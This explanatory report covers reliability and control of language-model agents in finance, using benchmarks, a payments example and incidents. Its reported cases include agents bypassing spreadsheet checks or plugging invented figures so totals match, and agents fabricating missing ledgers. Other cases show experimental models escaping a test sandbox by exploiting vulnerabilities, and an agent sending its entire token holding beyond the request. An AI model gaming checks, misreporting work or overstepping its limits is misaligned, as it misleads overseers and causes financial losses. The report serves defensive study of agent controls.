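# Reliable and controllable language-model agents in finance: verification, limits on action and fallback

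## What a financial agent does and why its actions need limits

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses actions towards a goal and other software carries them out. In finance the goal might be to pay a supplier, rebalance a portfolio, reconcile two sets of accounts or assess a loan application. The model only produces text, which the surrounding software turns into a payment or an order. A firm that wants to limit what the agent can do therefore has to set those limits mainly in that software.

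### The loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a cycle of planning, acting and observing. In a payments department, the agent reads its input (instructions, a document, the results of earlier steps), decides what to do next, calls a tool, and reads the result, which becomes input for the next round. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

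A tool call is a structured request from the model to outside software, such as "pay this supplier this amount". *Agentic AI For Finance*, a guide from the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes how tool calls work. Developers define each tool by a name, a short description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and supplies the inputs, then the firm's own code runs the tool and passes the result back. The model therefore has no direct access to the bank, and a payment goes through only if ordinary software carries out the request.

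The harness is all the software around the model (instructions, tools, checks, memory, logs). Reid and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the part that runs the loop, and call the software that adds tools and memory the scaffold. Either way, a firm that changes this software changes the agent, even if the model stays the same. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in October 2026 that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026).

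In this example, an invented firm with made-up figures uses an agent to pay 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The invoices average €2,000, so the agent pays out €20 million a month. Each invoice takes eight steps, which adds up to 80,000 steps a month.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | The supplier's document | Name, items, amount, bank details |
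| 2. Identify the supplier | The firm's supplier list | One supplier record |
| 3. Find the purchase order | The order system | The order behind the invoice |
| 4. Match the delivery | Warehouse receipts | Quantities that arrived |
| 5. Compute the amount due | Prices, tax, credits | A sum in euros |
| 6. Check the bank details | The account on file | A match or a mismatch |
| 7. Choose the date | Due date, discount terms | A payment date |
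| 8. Submit the payment | The results so far | An instruction to the bank |

Suppose an invoice bills 40 boxes of paper at €50 each, €2,000 in total, but the warehouse receipt shows only 38 boxes. A fixed script compares the two quantities and, because they differ, queues the invoice for a clerk. A chatbot given the same documents explains that two boxes are missing but takes no action. An agent can look for a second receipt. If it finds one for two boxes that came the next day, it pays the full €2,000. If it finds nothing, it can propose paying 38 × €50 = €1,900.

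Nobody wrote either path in advance. A firm would want an agent for this job because it can work out the steps itself, but this freedom also lets it choose a second receipt that belongs to a different order.

The industry does not agree on what separates an agent from a script. The CFA Institute notes that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a language model performs set tasks along a path fixed by developers. OpenAI clearly distinguishes agents only from single exchanges with a model. The CFA Institute expects finance to favour workflows because they are easier to control and predict. The invented firm's agent falls between the two, because the order of its eight steps is fixed but it chooses what to look up, and how often, within a step.

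### Where firms run agents

This loose vocabulary affects what adoption figures mean. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives the most detailed count. In its survey of 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI. A Reuters article carried by TechCentral (2026) repeated the figure in June, alongside news of the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance on AI.

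The 52% of firms counted as "active" include those still piloting agents. Some 29% were at the pilot stage, and only 23% had reached the later stages, which the Centre calls scaling and transforming. Cambridge Judge Business School's own announcement, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "experimenting", which is more accurate for the more than half of them that were only piloting. The often-mentioned lead of fintechs over traditional institutions is also mostly in pilots, at 33% against 24%. In deployment, the figures are 25% and 23%.

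The 23% figure could be too high or too low. Firms took part voluntarily and rated themselves, and the Centre warns that institutions keen on AI may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the figure. The sample also leans towards small firms, which probably lowers it a little, since 20% of firms with fewer than 50 staff had deployed agents, compared with 26% of larger ones. The Centre cites a separate survey by the chipmaker Nvidia that found a similar share, with 21% of institutions having agents in production, though Nvidia has an interest in the result.

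Neither number measures how many of these agents can move money. The Centre's count covers agentic AI in any part of a firm. For AI in general, its respondents most often reported full deployment in software engineering (42%), and an agent that drafts code for a bank's programmers poses a very different risk from one that submits payments.

The evidence on the largest American banks is thinner. The Hindustan Times reported in the autumn of 2026 that all the major US banks deploy agentic AI in areas including payments and wealth management. The article does not separate pilots from full use, and it gives no source for the claim.

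The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026 draft) describes a large international bank whose agent watches for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. The agent is in full use, but the bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period in 2025. That is a before-and-after comparison at one bank, so other causes may account for part of the fall.

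Trading is similar but at an earlier stage. The Board found little evidence of fully autonomous trading by generative AI (systems that create text or other content), but firms are exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare order instructions.

### What makes finance demanding

Reid and colleagues observe that agents work best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Code can also check some parts of a payment, such as the sum or the account number. But payment errors often take longer to surface, because a supplier who wasn't paid may not complain for three weeks, and one who was paid twice may never report it.

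Some payment systems settle within seconds, and a settled instant payment is an irreversible action, meaning one that the firm cannot undo by its own decision. The firm can ask the recipient to return the money, or sue, but the outcome then depends on somebody else. A wrong entry in the firm's own ledger is reversible, because the firm can add a correcting entry. A mistaken share purchase is only partly reversible, because the firm can sell the shares again but must accept whatever price the market then offers.

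Because an agent works quickly, a single fault can also affect many payments. The Financial Stability Board's draft, quoted by TechCentral, warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". The invented firm handles 10,000 invoices over 20 working days, or 500 a day. If a fault runs through one day's batch before a clerk looks at it, it affects 500 payments totalling €1 million.

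Against this, waiting is usually cheap. Suppose late payment costs the invented firm interest at 8% a year. Holding a €2,000 invoice for one day then costs

€2,000 × 0.08 / 365 ≈ €0.44.

Sending the same €2,000 to the wrong account and never getting it back costs €2,000. That is roughly 4,560 times (365 / 0.08) the cost of a one-day delay, whatever the size of the invoice. If we ignore the clerk's time, a one-day hold is worth it whenever it lowers the chance of losing the whole payment by more than 1 in 4,560.

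The result depends on the terms of the invoice. If the supplier offers a 2% discount for prompt payment and the hold would forfeit it, the delay costs about €40 and the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 50. Errors cost more than delays in ordinary supplier payments, but this is not true of all of finance. An order to sell in a falling market may be worth little a day later, and a fraud warning that arrives after the transfer cannot prevent it. A firm should therefore redo the calculation before assuming the same result elsewhere.

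Finally, a person or firm, rather than the agent, must be legally responsible for each action. The Financial Stability Board states that a firm which adopts its practices still has to meet its local legal and regulatory obligations. Regulators and firms differ on who should be responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed responsibility primarily on the regulated institution, their most common answer, compared with 18% of financial firms. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was to decide case by case. Only 9% of the regulators favoured having the firm and its software vendor share responsibility.

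### Soft instructions and hard limits

The invented firm might write "never pay more than €10,000 without approval" in the agent's instructions. This is a soft instruction, a rule that the model receives as text and may misread or ignore. Or the firm can set its payment software to reject any request above €10,000 that lacks an approval record, and prevent the model from creating one. This is a hard limit, which software enforces and the model cannot change. The CFA Institute draws the same distinction between text-based guardrails and programmatic controls, giving the example of a gatekeeper that blocks trades larger than 5% of a portfolio.

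With a soft instruction, the model must both interpret the rule and obey it. If it misreads an invoice for €12,000 as one for €1,200, it will detect no conflict with the instruction. Software enforces the hard limit by checking the request the model submits, so it will block a request for €12,000 regardless of how the model read the invoice.

An incident in July 2026 made software-enforced limits on agents a live concern for banks rather than just a design preference. During cybersecurity tests, experimental OpenAI models escaped the environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and reached systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. According to one unnamed source in the Hindustan Times, the episode showed that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions. This is one anonymous opinion, but the reasoning holds without it. The models also got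 past software controls by exploiting vulnerabilities in them, so hard limits can fail too if the code that enforces them is flawed.

A firm cannot write every instruction as a hard limit. Code can compare an amount with a ceiling or an account number with a list, but it can do little to enforce an instruction such as "query anything odd about the delivery". The agent would still do its job worse without that instruction. The sensible division is to leave matters of judgement to written instructions and to put any rule whose breach would cost significant money in code, as far as code can express it.

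### Four aims

A firm that lets an agent act on its behalf needs the whole system, both model and harness, to provide reliability, verification, limits on action and fallback.

Reliability means that the agent gets the same kind of task right time after time, even when the invoice is a bad scan or the supplier has changed its name. Reid and colleagues describe capability as success under given conditions and reliability as success across repeated trials. An agent may be able to handle every invoice and still get a different 1% of them wrong each month, which at the invented firm is 100 invoices worth €200,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses an approach from safety-critical engineering to assess whether a system behaves the same way on every run, degrades gracefully when conditions change and can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how severe the consequences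 are when it does. The paper argues that greater capability does not automatically make an agent more reliable. If so, a firm that switches to a stronger model has to measure reliability again.

Verification means testing a step against evidence other than the agent's own account of it. The agent's report that the bank details match is only a claim, which separate code can verify by comparing the account number in the payment request with the one on file. Verification is most useful just before step 8, because the firm can easily repeat the first seven steps but may not be able to undo the eighth.

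Bounded action means setting hard limits on what an agent can do, so that the firm knows, before the agent runs, the most it could lose. Suppose the payment software pays only accounts on file, with a maximum of €10,000 per payment and €1.2 million a day. Then the most the agent can pay out in a day is €1.2 million, all to known suppliers, even if the model behaves badly, as long as the software enforces the limits. A €2,000 payment for goods that never arrived would still pass all three limits, so the firm also needs verification to catch such payments, and the limits cap the loss from those it misses.

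Fallback is what the firm has prepared to do when the agent fails, a check stops it or a service goes down. For a supplier invoice, this can be as simple as holding the payment and passing it to a clerk, which costs 44 cents a day. Some work is harder to pause, such as fraud screening, because transactions keep coming after a bank switches off the agent that screens them. Banks have begun testing backup processes for such functions, according to one of the Hindustan Times's sources.

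## How agents fail at financial tasks

When an agent pays the wrong amount, it often made the mistake several steps before the payment. If the agent reads the warehouse receipt for another order at step 4, it will compute a wrong sum at step 5 and submit it at step 8, even if it does the arithmetic and makes the payment request correctly. To repair the fault, the firm has to find the step where it started. The firm's main evidence is the trace, the full record of one run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls, checks and results.

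### Seven kinds of failure

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on earlier research and recorded failures to classify failures separately by what went wrong, the stage of the work at which it happened, and the capability the agent lacked. The table below sorts failures only by what went wrong, with examples from the invented firm.

| Failure | Example | How it shows in the books or logs |
|---|---|---|
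| Wrong data or document | The agent uses a receipt from another order | The order numbers on the receipt and the invoice differ |
| Wrong tool or argument | It requests an instant payment instead of a scheduled one | The tool call differs from the result of the earlier steps |
| Wrong calculation | It adds tax twice | The inputs are right, but a second calculation gives another sum |
| Skipped step | It never compares the bank details | The log has no lookup of the account on file |
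| Repeated action | It gets no reply from the bank and pays again | The bank statement has two debits for one invoice |
| False report of completion | It marks an invoice as paid after the bank refused the payment | The ledger has a payment that the bank statement lacks |
| Action beyond the request | It settles a supplier's other invoices too | A payment has no instruction behind it |

A clerk who compares the ledger with the bank statement will find a double or missing payment, but a skipped step may leave no trace in the books. If the agent stops checking suppliers' bank details in a month when they all happen to be correct, the accounts still balance, and someone would have to read the logs to learn that the firm had risked paying the wrong account.

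One run can also contain several of these failures, each caused by the one before.

### Finding the data and delivering the result

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, December 2025), a master's dissertation, found that an agent's arithmetic was rarely the main problem. Milsom gave an agent 12 assistant-level tasks, such as adding up a client's assets, preparing a year-end tax summary or arranging a meeting with a colleague. The agent worked in a simulated office with a document store, a client database, a chat system and an issue tracker. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in the open-source harness OpenHands.

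Milsom divided the tasks into 49 checkpoints. Programs tested most of them by recomputing the figures or checking that the finished file was in the right place. A task counted as complete only if all its checkpoints passed. The agent attempted each task once with a brief description and once with detailed instructions that named the files, their locations and the required output.

| | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions |
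|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average actions per task | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.137 | $0.124 |

The agent's most common problem was getting access to files. It requested them from web addresses that required a login or did not exist, and got an error page. In several tasks it then made up the missing ledgers or balances and carried on. This was the most dangerous failure in the study because it produced a plausible report with false figures instead of an obvious technical fault.

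Detailed instructions helped the agent most with finding the data it needed. On the task of adding up a client's assets, the agent with brief instructions never opened the three source files and passed one of five checkpoints. It passed all five when its instructions included the file locations.

The agent also failed at delivery. It produced correct files but used the wrong upload command, or composed chat messages that it never sent. More detailed instructions did little to fix this, and the pass rate stayed at about 36% on the three tasks that depended most on messages and coordination. Calculation mistakes were less common, though the agent did mishandle tax bands.

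The study used 12 tasks, synthetic data and one old model, so a firm cannot use it to predict how often a current agent will fail. Newer tests support its finding that arithmetic is seldom the main obstacle. *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a set of 928 expert-written research questions published in June, found that once software handles the arithmetic, most remaining failures come from finding the right source and setting up the problem.

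Agents can choose the wrong figure from financial data because two figures with the same label can measure different things. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) lists typical errors, such as confusing a balance on one date with a total over a period, or a month-to-date figure with a year-to-date one. Suppose a supplier's statement shows €6,000 billed so far this year, including the current invoice of €2,000. An agent that mistakes the yearly total for the invoice amount overpays by €4,000 without making an arithmetic error.

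Agents can also reach correct results using data they were not allowed to use. In *BuySideFlow* (November 2026), nine combinations of model and harness attempted 408 investment-research tasks. They passed 27.0% of 3,672 runs, and the best combination passed 36.8%. An audit of 380 runs with correct results found that 193 (50.8%) had broken the benchmark's point-in-time rule, which limits the agent to data available at the date in question. Among 520 audited runs with wrong results, 66.3% had broken the rule.

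A firm that tests its agent only on final answers may approve a faulty method. For example, a hypothetical agent could match an invoice to the wrong receipt and still pay the right sum because the wrong and correct receipts both list 40 boxes. It could overpay when the quantities differ.

### Work that only looks finished

Spreadsheet tasks give the clearest evidence that agents produce work that looks complete but is unsound. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents 25 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company or modelling a debt-funded takeover. Finance professionals also did ten of the tasks, and human graders scored their workbooks alongside those of agents using GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

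| Ten graded tasks | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time per task | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Workbooks that needed rebuilding from scratch | 1 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the human on three of the ten tasks. The six-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the professionals is a rough estimate, because there were only ten tasks and different people graded the human and agent workbooks. The errors the graders described are more useful than the gap to someone building an agent.

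Both agents often replaced formulas with fixed values. Suppose sales are 100 and the forecast assumes 10% growth. The forecast cell should multiply 100 by 1.10 and display 110. If the agent types 110 instead, the sheet looks the same, but when an analyst lowers the growth rate to 5%, the cell still displays 110 rather than 105. The agents also linked forecasts to the wrong periods and combined unrelated quantities in one formula. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with labels in white font, to imitate a single built-in spreadsheet function.

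Krumdick and colleagues found that neither agent meaningfully checked its own work. When a workbook contained checks, the agents sometimes bypassed them or built them so that they had no effect. For example, the two sides of a balance sheet must have equal totals, and the agents often made the totals match by inserting an invented figure.

The same behaviour would be easy to miss in payments. If an invoice bills 40 boxes at €50 and only 38 arrived, an agent could add a €100 "adjustment" so that the invoice and the delivery record agree. The comparison would then pass and the firm would overpay by €100.

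An agent can look over its finished work without checking that it is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 frequently opened its spreadsheets and inspected them on screen but scored lower than GPT-5.4.

*FINCOSMOS* (November 2026) describes the same problem in agents that design investment strategies. An agent may build a strategy the user did not request, or test one on past prices using information from later dates, and still produce a report as convincing as a correct one. No agent completed the whole workflow. *FINCOSMOS* concludes from its experiments that grading by user approval, or by a second language model, would have counted these silent failures as successes. The test had only ten tasks. Most agent turns reached a five-minute limit, so agents with more time might do better.

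### The $250,000 transfer

Lobstar Wilde, an agent running on the OpenClaw harness, controlled its own cryptocurrency wallet. In February 2026, a stranger on the social network X asked it for 4 units of the cryptocurrency SOL, then worth about $320. The agent instead sent its entire holding of another token, about 52 million units, which was worth far more than the stranger had requested.

K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), an article syndicated from the comparison site Finder, values the transfer at about $250,000, which was the agent's own figure, and presents the case as a misread instruction. The best first-hand account gives a different sum and a different cause. It comes from Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built the agent, writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He rules out prompt injection (text planted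 to make an agent follow someone else's instructions) and describes this sequence:

1. The conversation came to include a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed, and the provider rejected every further request.
2. Pash started a new session, which erased the agent's working memory of the conversation. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it compresses a long conversation, but a crash did not trigger that step.
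3. The agent reread its old messages and picked up its habit of buying tokens and giving them to people who asked. It did not recover the fact that it already held millions of tokens, a gift from the stranger who had created them.
4. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and took the whole 52 million for its purchase.
5. It sent them all.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives another explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. Pash's version is more plausible, because an error of three decimal places would have matched the agent's entire holding only by coincidence. But he is the only source for what happened inside the session. SolanaFloor's report repeats his explanation without independently testing it.

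In every account, the agent meant to make a small gift but transferred all it held of the token. Estimates of the transfer's value include the $250,000 in the headlines, Pash's figure of roughly $450,000, and the $441,000 given in an OECD incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers.

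In the terms of the table above, the agent used wrong data, treating an old balance as a new purchase, and so acted beyond the request. A $500 limit per transfer in the wallet software would have stopped the payment even with the balance wrong. Pash also misjudged how much he could lose. He gave the agent $50,000 and lost about nine times that, because the agent could also spend what strangers had given it.

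### How errors add up over eight steps

A fault at any of the invented firm's eight steps can spoil the payment. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all eight steps are right is

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.9227,

which leaves 10,000 × (1 − 0.9227) ≈ 773 faulty invoices a month. At 99.9% per step, the same calculation gives about 80. To have no more than 100 faulty invoices a month, the firm needs each step to be right about 99.87% of the time.

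A faulty invoice is not always a lost payment, since a wrong payment date costs far less than a wrong bank account.

The estimate of 773 faulty invoices assumes that steps fail independently, which can make it too high. At 99% accuracy per step, each step goes wrong on 100 invoices a month. The total is 100 if every step goes wrong on the same invoices and 800 if no invoice goes wrong twice, so 773 is close to the maximum for this error rate.

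Some overlap between errors is likely, because a bad scan causes errors at several steps. Suppose the agent is 99.9% accurate per step on 9,000 clean invoices and 90.9% accurate per step on 1,000 bad scans. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but the number of faulty invoices falls to about 606, of which about 534 are bad scans. If the firm sends all the bad scans to a clerk, the agent is left with about 72 faulty invoices.

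The true number is also lower if a later step catches an earlier mistake, but letting agents go back to earlier steps doesn't make them recover reliably. In *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Gharzeddine and Saab (2026) let agents built on small models return to any earlier part of a task. This helped in simulated household tasks, where the agents had to search for things, but often just added work in crafting tasks with a fixed order. On financial research questions, success stayed low however the agents moved between steps, because they struggled to find and use good evidence.

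The estimate can also be too low. A firm may have measured the 99% accuracy by testing each step separately with clean, correct inputs. If each step is 98% accurate in daily use, the number of faulty invoices almost doubles, to about 1,492.

If errors are independent, the number of faulty invoices also varies little from month to month, with about 95% of months having between 720 and 826. But if the agent saves a wrong bank account in the supplier list, every later invoice from that supplier has the same error, so a supplier that sends 300 invoices a month accounts for 300 faulty payments. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a spreadsheet. If a model of daily cash flows omits a single $100 expense, the cash balance is wrong on every later day. When errors spread like this, a monthly average is a poor guide to the worst month.

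### What better models change

Newer models score higher on financial tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests models, runs a benchmark in which agents answer questions about public companies' filings. According to Milsom, the best agent in the original 2025 paper on this benchmark answered about 46.8% correctly. As of 4 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) with 64.37%, although the two versions of the benchmark may not be strictly comparable.

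Vals AI then introduced harder questions and stricter grading. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) gave these scores on 29 October 2026, with every model in the same harness:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 42.98% | Gemini 4 Argon: 65.40% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 51.51% | Claude Opus 5.5: 58.59% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 51.76% | GPT-6 Astra: 53.54% |

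Because the harness was the same, these gains come from the models. The gains are uneven. The scores include partial credit, and the highest is still only about two thirds of the available credit. The best result is lower when an answer must pass every check, though Vals AI gives it as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. In financial modelling, the hardest category, the best agent scored 34.5%. These scores may be too high, because three language models graded the answers, and Krumdick and colleagues found that their own model judge consistently overrated agents' work.

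MBABench-2.0, published in October 2026, shows which kinds of error agents still make, which a total score alone does not. Poeltl and colleagues asked more than 20 agents to build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents with weaker models or harnesses passed none. Most of the numerical errors came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement. For example, one agent misread the instructions and built a spreadsheet in which staff received a full month's salary twice a month.

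Misreadings are harder to notice than technical faults, because a failed upload produces an error message, while a payment based on a misread contract looks normal. Suppose an agent makes 50 technical errors and 50 misreadings a month, and a new model removes 40 of the technical errors but only 10 of the misreadings. The firm then has half as many errors, but four in five are misreadings.

Other failures depend on the harness. Poeltl and colleagues found that the harness appears to substantially affect the quality of the finished spreadsheet. Milsom's agent passed ten more checkpoints with the same model when its instructions named the right files. In Pash's case, no model could have prevented the crash, because the provider rejected the request before it reached the model. A better model might still have detected that 52 million tokens cost more than $300.

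A firm can guard against repeated payments and skipped steps with ordinary code, without waiting for a better model. The code can block a second payment with the same invoice number, or any payment without a recorded comparison of the bank details. Code helps much less when the agent misunderstands a delivery note, and in that case a stronger model may be the main improvement available.

Even if a new model cut the error rate at each step from 1% to 0.1%, about 80 of the invented firm's invoices each month, worth €160,000 in total, would still contain a fault. A clerk who checked 100 invoices at random would find, on average, fewer than one faulty invoice.

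## Deciding what to delegate and writing the instructions

Some errors will get through even with a much better model, so the invented firm has to decide which of the agent's actions it can tolerate mistakes in. It should decide this for each action rather than for whole tasks, because "handle supplier invoices" includes both looking up a receipt, which changes nothing, and submitting a payment, which the firm may be unable to undo.

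### Sorting actions

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists factors that make an agent riskier. They include whether it can change data or only read it, and whether the firm can easily reverse the changes. A firm can turn these factors into a procedure by asking three questions about every action the agent's tools allow:

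1. How much could one such action lose at most?
2. Can the firm undo it by its own decision?
3. How long would it take someone to notice a mistake?

The time to detection matters because an agent with a fault repeats it:

largest total loss = largest loss per action × actions per day × days until someone notices.

If the invented firm makes 500 payments a day and the only limit is €10,000 per payment, a one-day fault could cost it up to €5 million. The daily limit lowers that maximum to €1.2 million. If nobody notices the fault for three weeks (15 working days), the maximum loss rises to €18 million. Having a program compare payments with orders every evening brings it back down to €1.2 million. These figures are far above any likely loss, but the firm can calculate them before it has any data on the agent's errors.

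The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

- **Act alone:** the firm can undo the action itself, and the largest total loss is small.
- **Act within limits:** the firm cannot undo the action, but software can cap the loss at an amount the firm accepts.
- **Propose only:** no useful cap is low enough, but a person can judge each case on the evidence.
- **Never:** the action would loosen the agent's own limits, or nobody could review it properly. The agent does not get the tool.

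Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a similar scheme for software security and calls reversibility the most important criterion. Under this scheme, only people can change an agent's limits. An independent check can justify giving the agent more autonomy, while the risk that an outsider can shape what it reads calls for less. When a decision cannot wait for a person, as with a card payment that may be fraudulent, the agent must either act within limits or not be used. Ghanem argues for these rules but does not test them on a working system.

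IMDA describes how Dayos, a software firm, sorted its agent's work by scoring internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, including changes to the chart of accounts (the list of categories in a firm's ledger), it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The most severe 10% includes security changes. The case study reports savings on licences but no error rates, so it is evidence that firms can sort work this way, but not that doing so prevents losses.

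### The invoice agent's actions

| Action | Largest loss | Can the firm undo it? | Time to detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | None until a payment follows | Nothing to undo | Before payment, if a check finds it | Act alone |
| Match an invoice to a receipt | A wrong entry in the firm's records | Yes, with a correcting entry | Before payment, or at month-end | Act alone |
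| Pay a known supplier up to €10,000 | €1.2 million a day | No | One day, with an evening comparison | Act within limits |
| Pay a known supplier more than €10,000 | The whole invoice | No | One day | Propose only |
| Change a supplier's bank details | €450,000 for one large supplier | The record, but not the payments | About three weeks | Never |

The agent can read and match without approval only because other software separates those steps from the bank. If a match automatically released the payment, the firm would have to classify matching as a payment.

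Changing a supplier's bank details can divert large sums, even though the edit itself moves no money and a clerk can reverse it in seconds. For a supplier that sends 300 invoices a month, a wrong account diverts €30,000 a day (15 payments of €2,000), or €450,000 if the supplier complains after 15 working days. The payment limits would not stop these payments, because each is below €10,000 and the edit adds the wrong account to the list of approved accounts that the limits rely on.

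If the bank details on an invoice differ from the firm's records, it is safer for the agent to hold the invoice and report the difference than to prepare the change for a clerk to approve. Preparing the change would save little work, since the clerk should phone the supplier on a known number anyway, and a neatly prepared change might tempt the clerk to skip the call.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI agents, recommends keeping a register of what the team has delegated, with how much autonomy and why, and how well the agent has performed. It treats taking work back from an agent as routine, because teams under pressure tend only to delegate more. The firm should reconsider which tasks to delegate whenever the agent gains a tool, since a tool for correcting suppliers' postal addresses may also be able to change their account numbers.

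### DX Terminal Pro

The firm has to write instructions for the actions it delegates, and small changes in wording can have large effects. The most detailed evidence comes from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading contest in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,505 agents traded real ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, that users had deposited in individual vaults. The agents took about 300,000 actions recorded on the blockchain and traded about $20 million.

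Roughly every five minutes, the harness gave each agent current prices, its holdings, its recent decisions and its user's instructions. The agent then had to buy, sell or do nothing ("observe"). All the agents used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. They could trade only 12 memecoins, speculative tokens whose price depends mostly on attention, and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade.

The researchers belong to DXRG, the group that built and ran the contest, so they were studying their own product. In its launch announcement, DXRG (2026) promoted elimination rounds that would leave a single token and invited readers to "Follow the Chaos Live". This setting is very different from a payments department, but the study is still useful because it connects each instruction to the prompt, the agent's stated reasoning and the trade that followed.

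Some of the controls that users saw were text, and others were software:

| Control | Form |
|---|---|
| Five sliders, from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification | Text in the agent's prompt |
| Written strategies, each with a priority and an expiry date | Text in the agent's prompt |
| Largest share of ether per trade, between 5% and 100% | Software |
| Largest acceptable slippage (the gap between expected and actual price) | Software |
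| List of permitted tokens, and balance checks | Software |
| Withdrawals and changes to settings | The agent had no access |

A user could easily confuse the trade-size slider with the software limit on the largest share per trade. Only the limit could stop a trade. The slider guided the agent, which spent about 2% of its available ether at level 1 and about 95% at level 5.

The sliders worked in the contest, where agents traded on 2.8% of their turns at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. The result did not hold on the group's next platform, DXAP, which had the same five sliders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that written strategies there routinely overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more often than users had set. A user who treats a slider as binding may be relying on an instruction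 that the agent does not always follow.

The study's best-known figure, a 99.9% settlement rate, is the share of valid transactions submitted by the software that settled. It excludes requests the software rejected before submission. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests, the software rejects 200, and 799 of the remaining 800 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9%, although a fifth of the requests were unusable. The figure also doesn't measure whether trades followed the user's mandate, and it comes from a single internal source, according to the follow-up paper.

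### Failures and fixes

The team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks before launch. It replayed 3,000 saved situations with different versions of the prompt. These replays are stronger evidence about the effect of wording than the contest, where many things changed at once. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning, so some of the rates below depend on its labels.

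| Failure in tests before launch | Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | 57% of sell decisions | 3% | Describe past decisions as context and forbid made-up rules |
| Fixation on fees | 32.5% of observations | Under 10% | Mention fees alongside typical price moves |
| Soft numbers read as targets | The highest activity setting traded less than the middle one | Trading rose with the setting | Replace percentages with comparisons |
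| Misread token rules | 42.9% of capital invested | 78.0% | Explain the payout before the price crash |

**Invented rules.** Agents justified sales by citing "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2", which did not exist. They saw a record of their own recent decisions and treated it as precedent. The fix was to tell the agents that this record was not a guide to what they should do. Similarly, an invoice agent that sees it held a supplier's last three invoices could conclude that the firm always holds that supplier's invoices.

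The fall from 57% to 3% was measured in a test, and the results in the contest itself were worse. According to the follow-up, invented claims appeared in 41% to 54% of observations throughout, and in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% after three weeks. The trade rates cover all trades rather than sales alone, so they are not directly comparable with the test figures, but a firm should not expect a 3% rate in daily use.

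**Fixation on fees.** When the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, agents cited fees in 3% of their reasoning samples. After Barton and colleagues moved it to the first paragraph, the rate rose to 74%. They state that the model, the wording and the market did not change. The new prompt also introduced the numerical minimums described below, so the move may not explain the whole rise, but those minimums concerned how often to trade and gave agents no obvious reason to mention fees.

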